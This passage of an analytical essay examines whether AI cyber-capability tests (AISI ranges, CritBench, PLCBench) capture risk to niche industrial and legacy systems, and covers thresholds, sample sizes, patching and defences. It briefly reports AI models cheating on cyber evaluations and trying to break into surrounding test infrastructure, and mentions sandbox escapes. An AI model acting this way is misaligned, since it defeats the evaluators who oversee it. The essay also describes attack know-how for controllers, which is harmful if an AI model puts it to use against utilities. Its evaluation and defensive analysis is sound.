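Mythos Preview failed to complete the range in April. It got stuck in the range's office IT sections, so AISI warned against taking the failure as evidence that AI was still weak with industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 did not complete the range either, and Digital Watch reported that no model had yet done so.

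In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had received a later checkpoint, a copy of the same model saved later in its development, and concluded that large improvements do not always require a new release. With only ten attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%.

A completion rate for the whole range is also a poor measure of how well a model handles the industrial part. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model gets through the office network in 40% of its attempts and then succeeds with the industrial equipment in 75% of those. Another always gets through the office network but succeeds with the equipment only 30% of the time. Both complete the range in 30% of their attempts, but the first would be much more dangerous to a plant whose controllers are directly on the internet.

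| Invented model | Passes the office part | Then passes the industrial part | Completes the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| B | 100% | 30% | 30% |

AISI could test the two skills separately by starting some attempts inside the industrial network, or by using Meta's method of giving the model the result of a step it failed. Either change would have made the April test informative about industrial skill, even though the model got stuck.

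AISI's May post does not describe how Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, so it is unclear whether the model used the industrial equipment as the designers intended. In a complicated simulation, a model may reach the final goal by a route that nobody planned. Some of these routes are legitimate, since real attackers also look for the easiest way in, but others exploit a fault in the simulation that no real plant would have.

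In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI measured this tendency in simulations of ExploitGym's hardest tasks. In 56% of the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to get into the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Neither finding shows that Mythos Preview cheated in May, but a record of which industrial steps it completed, and how, would be better evidence than the total of three.

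### What AISI built next

After April, AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). On 1 December it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no way in planted by its builders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

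GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The article lists reasons for caution: no security team was watching the network, a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict public users. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the NCSC nevertheless said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

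Test results without safeguards are useful because attackers can also use open models, as Schneier warned. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months before. If that gap persists, people will be able to run a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra on their own hardware during 2027.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy in its abstract as an enterprise network and mentions no industrial equipment, although the name might suggest a power company's control room. The test is therefore not a follow-up to Cooling Tower. The result is still relevant to industrial sites that sit behind an office network, because Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network in April. A model that can reliably get through a well-protected company network removes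 one of the obstacles between an outsider and the plant.

AISI has also been making its targets better protected, which is a sensible response to models that beat undefended ones. In April it said that future ranges would include active monitoring, security software on individual computers and staff-style responses to incidents. In May it promised new ranges and more active defences. Its published plans do not mention making targets less familiar, which is a separate kind of difficulty. However, AISI's announcement names only the hardest range in the series, so the others may include industrial or unusual systems.

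Industrial tests exist elsewhere, including Booz Allen's mock factory and CritBench, a benchmark built by academic researchers. But a company deciding whether to release a model is more likely to act on the tests in its own safety policy.

### Whether harm to an unpopular system counts

Large AI developers publish frameworks that set thresholds for when a model's abilities are dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards or a delayed release. The wording of these thresholds affects what evaluators test. If harm through a niche platform doesn't count towards a threshold, developers can comply without testing for it.

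Meta's report gives two cyber thresholds. The first is automated end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network that follows best practice, such as one that is fully patched and requires multi-factor authentication. The second is automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical, previously unknown flaws in "current popular, security-best-practices software" before defenders can fix them.

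A model that could repeat the Iranian campaign against American controllers with no human help would not reach the first threshold, because the owners had left the controllers exposed. It would not reach the second either, because the attackers used the manufacturer's own software and did not need a previously unknown flaw. A model that found serious flaws in a bank's 40-year-old COBOL program would also fall short of the second threshold, because the program is neither popular nor likely to follow current security practice.

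Meta could defend this wording on two grounds. The thresholds are for catastrophic outcomes, and a weakness in popular, well-maintained software can spread harm widely. People can also attack badly protected systems without AI, as the controller campaigns of 2023 and 2026 showed, so a model adds less there. The second argument is strong for a controller with a default password, but weaker for a system that attackers have left alone because they don't understand it, since a model could help them understand it.

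Meta also judges a new model by comparison. It released Code World Model (CWM), a fairly small model, after finding that it did no better on cyber tests than open models already available for download. Comparison is a sound way to estimate added risk if the tests cover the relevant skills. A model trained heavily on controller manuals and plant documents might match its rivals on Cybench but be far better with industrial equipment, and Meta's three sets of practical tests would probably not reveal the difference. Meta lists gaps in those tests, including long attacks, cloud systems and realistic company networks, but does not mention niche platforms.

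OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which places a model at the company's highest level, Critical. The first is that the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. "Hardened" means strengthened against attack by the owner or maker.

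Neither of OpenAI's conditions requires a system to be popular, so a rare turbine controller could count if it were well protected, but not if it accepted commands from anybody. Meta's wording excludes unpopular systems as well as weak ones. Neither company's wording therefore covers weak systems, for which protection by obscurity matters most.

| | Popular | Unpopular |
|---|---|---|
| **Well protected** | Counts for Meta and OpenAI | Could count for OpenAI, but not as software under Meta's second threshold |
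| **Poorly protected** | Counts for neither | Counts for neither |

The table covers only the thresholds quoted here. OpenAI also has a lower level, High, which it first applied to a model's cyber abilities in February 2026.

OpenAI concluded in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. Besides the exploit tests, its experts had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI named no industrial or legacy target in support of this conclusion, so its definition of Critical covers more kinds of targets than its published evidence does.

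For Astra this made no practical difference, because the browser and operating-system results were enough to cross the threshold. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, restricted its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and trained it to refuse more harmful requests. In tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because a refusal to write an exploit can protect a controller as well as a browser, safeguards added after a model crosses the threshold on mainstream software may also cover niche platforms.

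The choice of targets has more effect on models that stay below the threshold. Their developers may release them with lighter safeguards or, as Meta did with CWM, publish the weights, which nobody can then recall. If such a model could already help a novice attack poorly protected, little-known systems, a threshold based on hardened or popular ones would give no warning. A modest score on common targets might also overstate what a model can do with rare ones, since GPT-4o and o3-mini were competent in Python but had almost no ability in Gleam and MoonBit.

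## Whether results on common targets predict results on rare ones

A model's score on browsers and company networks could overstate the danger to rare systems, since the model may have learned less about them, as the scores for Gleam and MoonBit suggest. The score could also understate the danger, because rare systems may be worse protected.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can break into 60% of the unprotected systems it tries on a common platform, but none of the well-protected ones. If only 10% of systems there are unprotected, it succeeds against 6% of all systems. On a rare platform, it can break into only 30% of unprotected systems, but half of all systems are unprotected, so it succeeds against 15% overall.

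| Invented platform | Model's skill | Systems without protection | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Rare | 30% | 50% | 15% |

Halving the model's skill on the rare platform did not make that platform safer than the common one. For attacks to succeed less often there, the model's skill would have to fall below 12%. An evaluator who tests only common targets measures the 60% but none of the other three inputs. The share of unprotected systems has to come from surveys, such as Censys's count of exposed controllers, because testing a model can't measure it.

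Protection can matter more than the choice of model. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same AI attacker on the same simulated networks with and without AI agents defending them. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when there was no defender and none against the best defence. In a simulated company, a defender cut the number of compromised machines by 45%.

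AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on ranges with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. But an undefended range may be the more realistic test for a small water utility with nobody watching its network.

### What CritBench measured

Evidence on whether skill carries over to rare targets comes mainly from industrial equipment. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks set in simulated electrical substations, where a grid changes voltage and switches lines on and off. Thirty tasks involved reading a substation's configuration files, 30 interpreting recorded network traffic, and 21 working with a live simulated device. The models had either general-purpose tools or software built for substation protocols.

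| Model | Reading files, general tools | Live device, general tools | Live device, purpose-built tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7% | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3% | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7% | 39.9% | 57.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4% | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80.5% | 25.5% | 82.4% |

The models knew the industry's terminology and could mostly read its files, but they did much worse when they had to change something on a live device and keep track of what happened. An evaluator with only general tools would have recorded that GPT-5.1 failed 40% of the live tasks, but much of that failure rate came from weak elicitation, since the model failed fewer than 2% with the right software.

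The tools also changed how the models ranked. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model, did better on the live device than MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3.5 with general tools, but came last by almost 20 points with the purpose-built ones. A test on an unfamiliar platform may therefore rank models by how well they work without purpose-built tools. That ability matters less if an attacker can write the tools or have a coding agent write them.

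The paper's overall averages are inconsistent. The text gives a success rate of 77.8% with the special tools and 58.1% without them, but the five models' combined scores in the table average about 83% and 65%. The text also gives GPT-5.1 an overall rate of 86.4%, while its combined scores in the table are 95.1% with the tools and 82.5% without them. The averages may cover different selections of runs. By either set of averages, the tools added 18 to 20 percentage points.

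Keppler and colleagues used software versions of published protocols in CritBench, not the makers' own firmware, so it tests whether models have scarce skills rather than whether they can work out secret details. The models it tested are also out of date, since the frontier models in Booz Allen's later test achieved every goal.

### The same models on four makes of controller

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, comes closer to the question because it varied the equipment and kept the task the same. It connected real PLCs from four manufacturers to simulated plants. Five models had to push each plant into a hazardous state and hold it there for 30 seconds. They could already reach the controller and had a description of the plant, but were not told how the controller communicated or which of its values mattered. Each model attempted every combination of four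 controllers and four simulated processes three times, and 75 of the 240 runs (31%) succeeded.

GPT-5.5 did best. It succeeded in 12, 11, 9 and 6 of its 12 runs on the four controllers. The weaker models fell off much faster:

| Model | Two easier controllers | Two harder controllers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
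| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had a few successes on one of the harder controllers and none on the other. An evaluator who had only the two easier controllers would have overestimated every model's success on the others. Applying the same correction to every model would not have fixed this, because GPT-5.5's success rate fell by about a third while three models' rates fell to zero.

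Most of the runs that failed did so early. On the two harder controllers, 96 of 120 runs ended without the model reading any valid data from the device. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a software controller with one widely supported interface. All of those runs managed to change a value that the process used, compared with 57% of runs on the real controllers. Among the runs that got that far, success rates were similar, at 50% on the software controller and 55% on the real ones. Unfamiliar equipment often kept models from getting started, but it didn't make the physical part of the job noticeably harder once they had.

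This pattern suggests that a rare platform's protection could disappear abruptly, because a model that learns to communicate with the device, or is given a tool that does, may already have most of the other skills it needs. Zhou and colleagues call difficulties like communicating with the device "eroding friction". Understanding the plant's process remained a separate obstacle. When the models received more detailed readings from the plant, their success rate after a relevant change rose from 44% to 64%.

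GPT-5.5 had failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it succeeded in 38 of 48 runs on real controllers when it started with access to them. The Cooling Tower result was therefore a very poor measure of its skill with controllers.

The experiment is a limited test of rarity because all four manufacturers are large, each interface appeared on only one controller, and the researchers had left the controllers open to changes. A controller that few plants use, with a secret protocol, could be much harder for a model to work out, or about as hard as the ones tested.

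### Rankings may not carry over either

Results on common targets might rank models correctly for rare ones even if they mispredict the scores. Evaluators could then run rare-platform tests only on the top-ranked models. The evidence that rankings carry over is mixed. GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models on ordinary cyber tests and also led on the controllers, but an October test by the security company Frenos produced a more surprising ranking.

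*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems using information it supplied. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, below the 36.2% achieved by the best foreign open-weight model. On AISI's ordinary cyber tasks, by contrast, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by several months.

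Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot compare their scores with the same models' scores on common targets. Some frontier models might also have scored lower because they refused to help rather than because they lacked skill. Frenos tested planning, which is easier than carrying out the plan. The company's technology chief told reporters that its set-up was simple and that better software around the models could have improved the results.

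Such software changes rankings on common targets too. Booz Allen scored 18 models on attacks against a company network, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the order no longer held once the firm added inexpensive software to a low-ranked model. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) found more generally that small changes to the instructions, tools or computing budget can reverse the result of an agent test.

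Expert judgement of how hard a target will be for AI is a poor substitute for testing. The security company Irregular sorts the 226 challenges in its FrontierCyber test, which use current software and hardware with no planted flaws, by how hard it expects them to be. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Irregular was right about the top level, Elite, where neither model solved anything, but below that its ratings barely predicted how often GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed. If specialists can't reliably predict difficulty for systems they know well, a guess about a mainframe or a turbine controller should be trusted even less.

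### What ten runs can show

Evaluators often have only about ten attempts per model on an expensive range. If a model fails all ten, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence, because a model with that rate would fail ten independent attempts in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 failures in a row.

Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on Cooling Tower, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. With so few attempts, small differences between models mean little. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's company network in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, which doesn't show that either was better.

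These limits apply only to the target that the evaluator used. If a model has never learned how a certain controller communicates, it may fail all ten runs for that reason alone and then succeed easily on another make of controller. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because the test contains only some of those questions.

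The same reasoning works for platforms. Let K be the number of platforms in a test and m the number of runs on each. Let B be the variance between platforms' true success rates, and W the variance between runs on one platform. If the platforms are a random sample, the variance of the average score is

B/K + W/(Km)

More runs on the same platforms reduce only the second term. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's average success rate over all platforms is 50% and that the rates on individual platforms typically differ from this by 25 points. An evaluator who can afford 40 runs could divide them in several ways:

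| How the evaluator uses 40 runs | Typical error in the estimated average |
|---|---|
| 40 runs on 1 platform | 26 points |
| 4 runs on each of 10 platforms | 10 points |
| 1 run on each of 40 platforms | 8 points |

Even a million runs on one platform would leave an error of 25 points. PLCBench's 240 runs are a lot for work with real equipment, but they cover only four controllers. Zhou and colleagues allowed for part of this problem by keeping the three repetitions of each combination together when they calculated their margins of error, but those margins don't apply to a fifth controller.

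A model's repeated failures on a rare platform are also weak evidence about how its successor will perform. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes private challenges on which models had scored close to zero before scores rose sharply.

### Ways to test more kinds of system

Testing more targets would help, but would not by itself justify a claim about untested systems. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with an old puzzle about induction. A set of results can fit several rules that give the same predictions for everything tested but different predictions for the next case. High scores on browsers, web applications and Linux fit the rules "this model can attack computers" and "this model can attack computers that thousands of people have written about" equally well. Only a test on a system that few people have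 written about can distinguish between them.

One remedy is for evaluators to group niche platforms into industrial controllers, mainframes, minority operating systems and rare languages, test several from each group and publish a score for each group. An overall average can hide large changes. If a new model scores 20 points higher on rare controllers and 20 points lower on browsers, an average that weights them equally stays the same.

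The sample would not be random, since no complete list of platforms exists and evaluators would tend to choose the ones they could buy. The rarest systems, which obscurity protects most, would be the most likely to be missing. But the formula suggests that testing even four or five makes of controller would be much more informative than extra runs on one.

Evaluators could also hold back some rare platforms and, before testing a model on them, write down the score they expect based on its results on common targets. If these predictions were consistently close across models, evaluators could reasonably use common targets in place of rare ones. Otherwise, the size of the errors would show how much to distrust a reassuring score. Reynolds similarly recommends that evaluators state exactly what they are claiming before they open the final set of test cases.

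NIST already runs something like this in other fields. Its AI Technology Evaluation programme, announced in July 2026, tests models on unseen data in a closed environment. Organisations that supply data must provide an original, non-public dataset and a "meaningful" task, according to Defense One (2026). The first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. A controller manufacturer or a bank could in principle supply a task in the same way, though a live system is harder to hand over than a set of images. Participation is voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could stay out.

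Tests on a wider range of systems need people who know the equipment. Even for an office network, Zero Energy, AISI had help from the American security company SpecterOps (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The network contained no "legacy clutter", the old systems that most real organisations have accumulated. A mainframe specialist or a plant engineer could supply some of these systems.

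Testing every model on every class would be slow, so evaluators might reserve the full set for models that meet a trigger. Sensible triggers include a sharp rise in reverse-engineering scores, training on large amounts of industrial or mainframe material, and a plan to publish the weights. If evaluators based the trigger only on common targets, they would be assuming that those results predict results on rare ones, which is still in doubt, and they would miss a model that was ordinary on browsers but unusually good with controllers. To guard against this, they could give every model a small set of rare-platform tasks and keep the expensive equipment for models that did well on those tasks or met another trigger.

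### Cost and dangerous test material

Developers can reasonably object that testing on physical equipment is expensive, since it requires the devices, people who can set them up and a way to restore them after each attempt. Running the models is cheap by comparison. In CritBench, a typical attempt by GPT-5.1 took 25 seconds and cost about three cents, so one pass through all 81 tasks would cost roughly $2.50. On Zero Energy, the median successful attempt cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

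PLCBench shows that testing on real controllers need not be prohibitively expensive either. Its 240 runs took 118 hours of controller time, or about 30 hours on each of four devices. The plants were simulated, so no pump or boiler could break. Software restored each controller's settings between runs, and the rules barred models from the management functions that can disable a device. These precautions make losing a controller, as in Forescout's experiment, less likely, but the rules also leave those functions untested. Evaluators could spread the remaining cost by sharing one set of equipment among many developers.

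The other objection is that a good test of attacks on rare systems is partly a kit for attacking them. This is a serious concern, because evaluators who want to measure the best a model can do have to build tools that attackers lack. CritBench's purpose-built software raised Qwen3.5's score on live tasks from 25.5% to 82.4%, and the same kind of help would be valuable to a criminal.

Testers can report results on rare platforms without publishing the attacks. Zhou and colleagues plan to release their framework, process models, scoring rules and results, but to withhold working attack scripts and full records of successful runs against the real controllers. Irregular publishes success rates for each level of difficulty and omits technical details of flaws that may still exist in people's systems. Testers of rare platforms could likewise restrict access to the tasks and publish a score for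 each class of platform. Naming the class instead of the product would also avoid telling attackers which controller was easiest for a model to attack.

Withholding detailed results also prevents readers from checking a summary score, and a single total may hide the one class in which an AI model has become dangerous. Reynolds suggests controlled access, secure test environments and independent auditors where the data is too sensitive to release. For a test on water-plant controllers, a government institute could examine the full records and confirm the published figures. The operators of those controllers would need more detail than the public, because a utility can't learn from a score for "industrial controllers" whether its own controller model was among those that failed.

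## Whether defenders of niche systems gain from the same tools

Scarce expertise kept both attackers and defenders away from niche platforms. In Alspach's article, Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint says there may be only 12 copies of a given industrial system in the world, which makes it very hard to develop protection for it. As a hypothetical example, if a protective product cost $240,000 to develop, 12 owners sharing the cost equally would each pay $20,000. If AI cut the development cost to $12,000, each would pay $1,000.

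Wieczorek thinks AI agents now make such tailored protection practical. He applies the same reasoning to attackers, who can afford to study a system they will never see again if it costs "$3 and three minutes". That figure is a guess made in conversation, and Forescout's port cost far more. Repairing a system also takes more work than attacking it, because somebody has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it and install it, while an attacker can stop after one flaw and one working exploit.

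### Finding the weakness

AI helps owners most at the first stage, because they can give it documents that an outsider would have to steal. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, used it to investigate whether an attack could leave too little time for a plant's recovery procedure to work. Operators follow this procedure after an alarm to make the process safe again.

The audit covered three test systems (a factory, a chemical plant and a water treatment plant) with controllers from different makers. The same workflow ran on all three without retuning for the platform. Of the 517 scenarios it produced, 392 (76%) ended with recovery either impossible or unsafe, with rates of 73% to 78% on each system. These figures measure how well the audit targets scenarios where recovery fails, not the share of attacks that would succeed on a real plant. With stronger security settings, the number of failed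 recoveries fell from 392 to 111.

The audit needs the plant's control programs, alarm rules, recovery procedures and operating records. When the researchers gave the language model only the goal, without the guidance drawn from that material, the share of scenarios that defeated recovery fell from 76% to 14%. An outsider with the same AI would therefore probably find far fewer such scenarios, unless they had copied the documents from the company's network.

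Abbas and colleagues also tried the audit on a commercial fertiliser plant, using 12 days of operating records and a simulation, without touching the working equipment. The audit found a weakness, which the plant's engineers confirmed. The plant responded without needing a patch, by changing its guidance so that operators intervene earlier and regularly inspect the equipment they would rely on. But the method doesn't work if a proprietary controller hides the information it needs, so a manufacturer's secrecy can keep owners from checking their own plants.

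The audit does not look for flaws in software. AI companies have aimed their most powerful searches for such flaws at popular products. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (October 2026) describes months of work applying an unreleased model to browsers, operating systems and other widely used software. A controller installed in 200 plants gets the same attention only if its maker, an owner or an attacker pays for it. The price may be modest, as Provos's repeat of the OpenBSD search suggests.

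### Writing the fix

AI is less reliable at repairing flaws. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recently disclosed flaws in open-source software, including Chrome and the Linux kernel. Each fix required changes in several parts of the program. The models made 6,480 attempts, and the researchers excluded 400 in which a model seemed to have looked up the real fix.

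| Outcome of the other 6,080 patches | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and left other behaviour alone | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the models had only correct guidance and fell to 15% when the guidance was wrong. An attempt cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, so each clean fix cost less than $10 on average. Working out which one of every four patches is clean takes more effort than generating them.

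Critics objected to the test. Wheeler's guide for software developers, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, summarises a review by the security company Trail of Bits. Some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and the models ran at default settings. Trail of Bits found that 86% of the patches blocked the exploit supplied with the flaw, but acknowledges that blocking one exploit is not a full repair. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* points out that the researchers never measured how often human programmers would have fixed the same flaws cleanly. The objection is fair, because without that figure the 26% can't show that people do better.

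*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a more careful test, still found a large gap between stopping a crash and repairing its cause. It gave 11 AI agents 213 repair tasks. The best three agents stopped the known crash more than 97% of the time, but they solved only about half the tasks when the researchers also tried other harmful inputs and checked that the program still worked as intended. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved.

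Shen and colleagues also found that, on an older set of tasks, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' published fixes, some of which the models had probably memorised. A niche platform has fewer published fixes to memorise, so success on popular projects may overstate how well AI can repair a niche one.

The models in 1Password's test also had the program's full source code. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose only flaws for which this code was available (*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The owner of a closed controller seldom has its source code, so in practice only the manufacturer can use AI to repair the controller. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, there may be nobody who can.

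Newer models may write better fixes. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that it is better at finding flaws. That improvement doesn't show how well it repairs them.

### Testing the fix

A computer can check an exploit more easily than a fix, because an exploit only has to work once on a test machine, while a fix has to close every route to the flaw without breaking the rest of the program.

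Developers of well-run projects write tests to check that a change doesn't break the program. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Northwestern University study of 112 flaws in 84 open-source projects. Patches from the newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the developers' own tests only about 61% of the time. Telling the AI how to build and test the code raised its success rate on C and C++ flaws by 20 percentage points. The owner of a 40-year-old business program may have no such tests, and the person who knew how to build it may have retired.

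Without good tests, an expert has to judge the patch. Mierczuk and colleagues, quoted by Wheeler, argue that checking a patch with confidence often takes as much understanding as writing one. Anthropic told 1Password that reviewers should run the code instead of just reading it, and that experts in the program should still have the final say. Experts on a niche platform are scarce, and attackers used to lack their knowledge. AI can now let an attacker manage without them, but the owner still needs them to approve the fix. Unlike most attackers, though, the manufacturer owns the device and can test on it.

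These stages can take a long time even for popular software. In a timeline that Willison reproduces, researchers used AI to find a flaw in PHP, a language behind many websites, on 19 August 2026. They reported it on 24 August, and the repaired version came out 58 days later, on 21 October. Microsoft was struggling to fix its flaws fast enough, according to the headline of ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026). A small controller maker has far fewer programmers than Microsoft, though it also has less code to repair.

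### How much time is left to install it

A published fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn this clue into an attack. For each of 21 flaws, they gave Claude Mythos Preview the old and new versions of the affected Windows components, but not the source code.

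For 18 of the flaws, the model wrote prototypes that crashed an unpatched machine, all within six hours and for about $2,200. For eight flaws, it then built exploits that took full control, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. All of them started from an ordinary account on the machine, so a real intruder would first need to gain access.

People used to take much longer to exploit published flaws. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 took a month or more. Companies still schedule updates as if attackers needed about that long. Microsoft's automatic service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices, and it does not force a restart until day 11.

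Industrial plants install fixes far more slowly. If a plant stops for maintenance once a year, a fix that comes out at a random time waits six months on average, more than 700 times as long as the model needed for its 18 prototypes. The model's speed on Windows may not carry over to a controller, because the researchers gave it a running copy of the vulnerable system and prepared the files with standard analysis software. An attacker would need a readable copy of the controller's update and probably the device itself. But even an attacker who took 100 times as long as the model would be ready in 25 days.

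More fixes can leave owners who are slow to install them worse off, since every published fix helps attackers and protects only the owners who install it. The number of fixes is rising quickly. Antipov reports that Microsoft's September update closed a record 966 flaws, and Anthropic says that a recent Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times as many patches as usual. Xiao and colleagues expect industrial and medical devices to become more exposed as it gets easier to turn a patch into an exploit.

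### Devices that nobody can patch

Owners keep controllers for decades because the machinery lasts that long and they have little reason to replace a controller that works. Replacing one means testing the whole process again. A plant produces nothing while it is stopped to install a patch, and some processes take days to restart safely. A water utility has to keep supplying its customers while it installs a patch.

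Some devices can't be patched at all. Lee (2026), in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, written for Cisco Talos, explains that many industrial and medical systems are certified only for a defined set of software, which the owner cannot easily change. Others depend on software that its maker no longer supports. Lee adds that even a device built on an unusual platform almost certainly contains common software components. A flaw that somebody finds in one of these components may therefore affect a rare device that nobody was studying.

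Lee recommends putting a firewall directly in front of such devices to inspect incoming messages and block attempts to exploit known flaws. This protects the devices without changing their software, but stops only attacks that the firewall recognises. Cisco sells firewalls of this kind.

### Rewriting old software

More ambitiously, Xiao and colleagues suggest rewriting critical components of the old code in languages such as Rust. AI has greatly reduced the work this kind of translation takes.

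Casey Ellis, who founded the security company Bugcrowd, believes that AI could rewrite much of today's deployed software within 18 months if it keeps improving at its current rate, but that nobody could practically deploy the result in that time (*Dichotomies*, 2026). Suppose a manufacturer rewrites its controller software in a month and has 2,000 plants to update. If its engineers can visit 20 plants a week, the visits will take 100 weeks even if every plant agrees to stop when they arrive, and faster AI would shorten only the month of rewriting.

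A bank can port old software more easily than an industrial plant can, because it can run the old and new programs on saved records and compare the results before switching over. A plant can't let two controllers drive the same valve. AI translation should therefore help owners of old business software sooner than owners of old controllers.

Rewriting the code would also leave some weaknesses in place. Ellis writes that attackers exploit bad configuration, misplaced passwords and unwise trust between systems, and considers these easier to attack and harder to fix at scale than the memory errors that Rust prevents. For example, a rewritten controller with a default password would still let in anyone who tried that password.

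### Who gets the strongest models first

AI companies have tried to give those defending systems a head start. Anthropic describes Project Glasswing, its programme for Mythos Preview, as a step towards "a durable advantage" for defenders. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*, the company initially offered the model only to a limited group of critical industry partners and open-source developers.

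Many minority operating systems are open source, so they can benefit from programmes that use AI to find and fix flaws in open-source code. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes to open-source projects from its work with OpenAI, and Google DeepMind (2025) said that its repair agent had already contributed 72 security fixes. A company that makes closed software for a few hundred plants gets little from such programmes.

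Such a company or a utility could in principle join as an industry partner, but these descriptions don't show whether any small ones did. Among US banks, at least, the large ones had Mythos before the smaller ones.

Access to an AI model would do little by itself for a small utility. Braham, the Minnesota town whose treatment plant went down in July, can't repair its controllers' software, whichever AI model it has. It would gain more if the controllers' manufacturer had the model and an engineer helped the town take its equipment off the internet.

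A head start also helps defenders only if they have time to use it, and open-weight models are just months behind. A manufacturer with six months' notice might find a flaw and release a fix. But a plant that shuts down once a year could still be waiting to install it when anyone can download a comparable model.

### Protection that survives a skilled attacker

If the fix may come too late or never, the owner needs protection that works even when the attacker understands the system completely. Disconnecting the system and keeping a manual fallback come closest to this.

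A remote attacker, however skilled, cannot reach a controller that has no outside connection. The attackers in the August advisory were looking for exposed controllers, and AI-written scripts cannot attack a controller once its owner has disconnected it. Keeping it disconnected is difficult and depends on the owner's discipline. Lee warns that staff and contractors add temporary links to move data or make a quick repair, and that these links tend to become semi-permanent.

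Manual fallback limits the harm after an attack has succeeded. If staff can run the pumps by hand, or a tower holds enough water, customers keep their supply whatever method the attacker used. A mechanical safety valve also works regardless of the attacker's skill, because no program controls it. But staff have to practise working by hand, and they can't run a machine that the attack has destroyed.

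Three other measures are worth having but give less protection against a better attacker:

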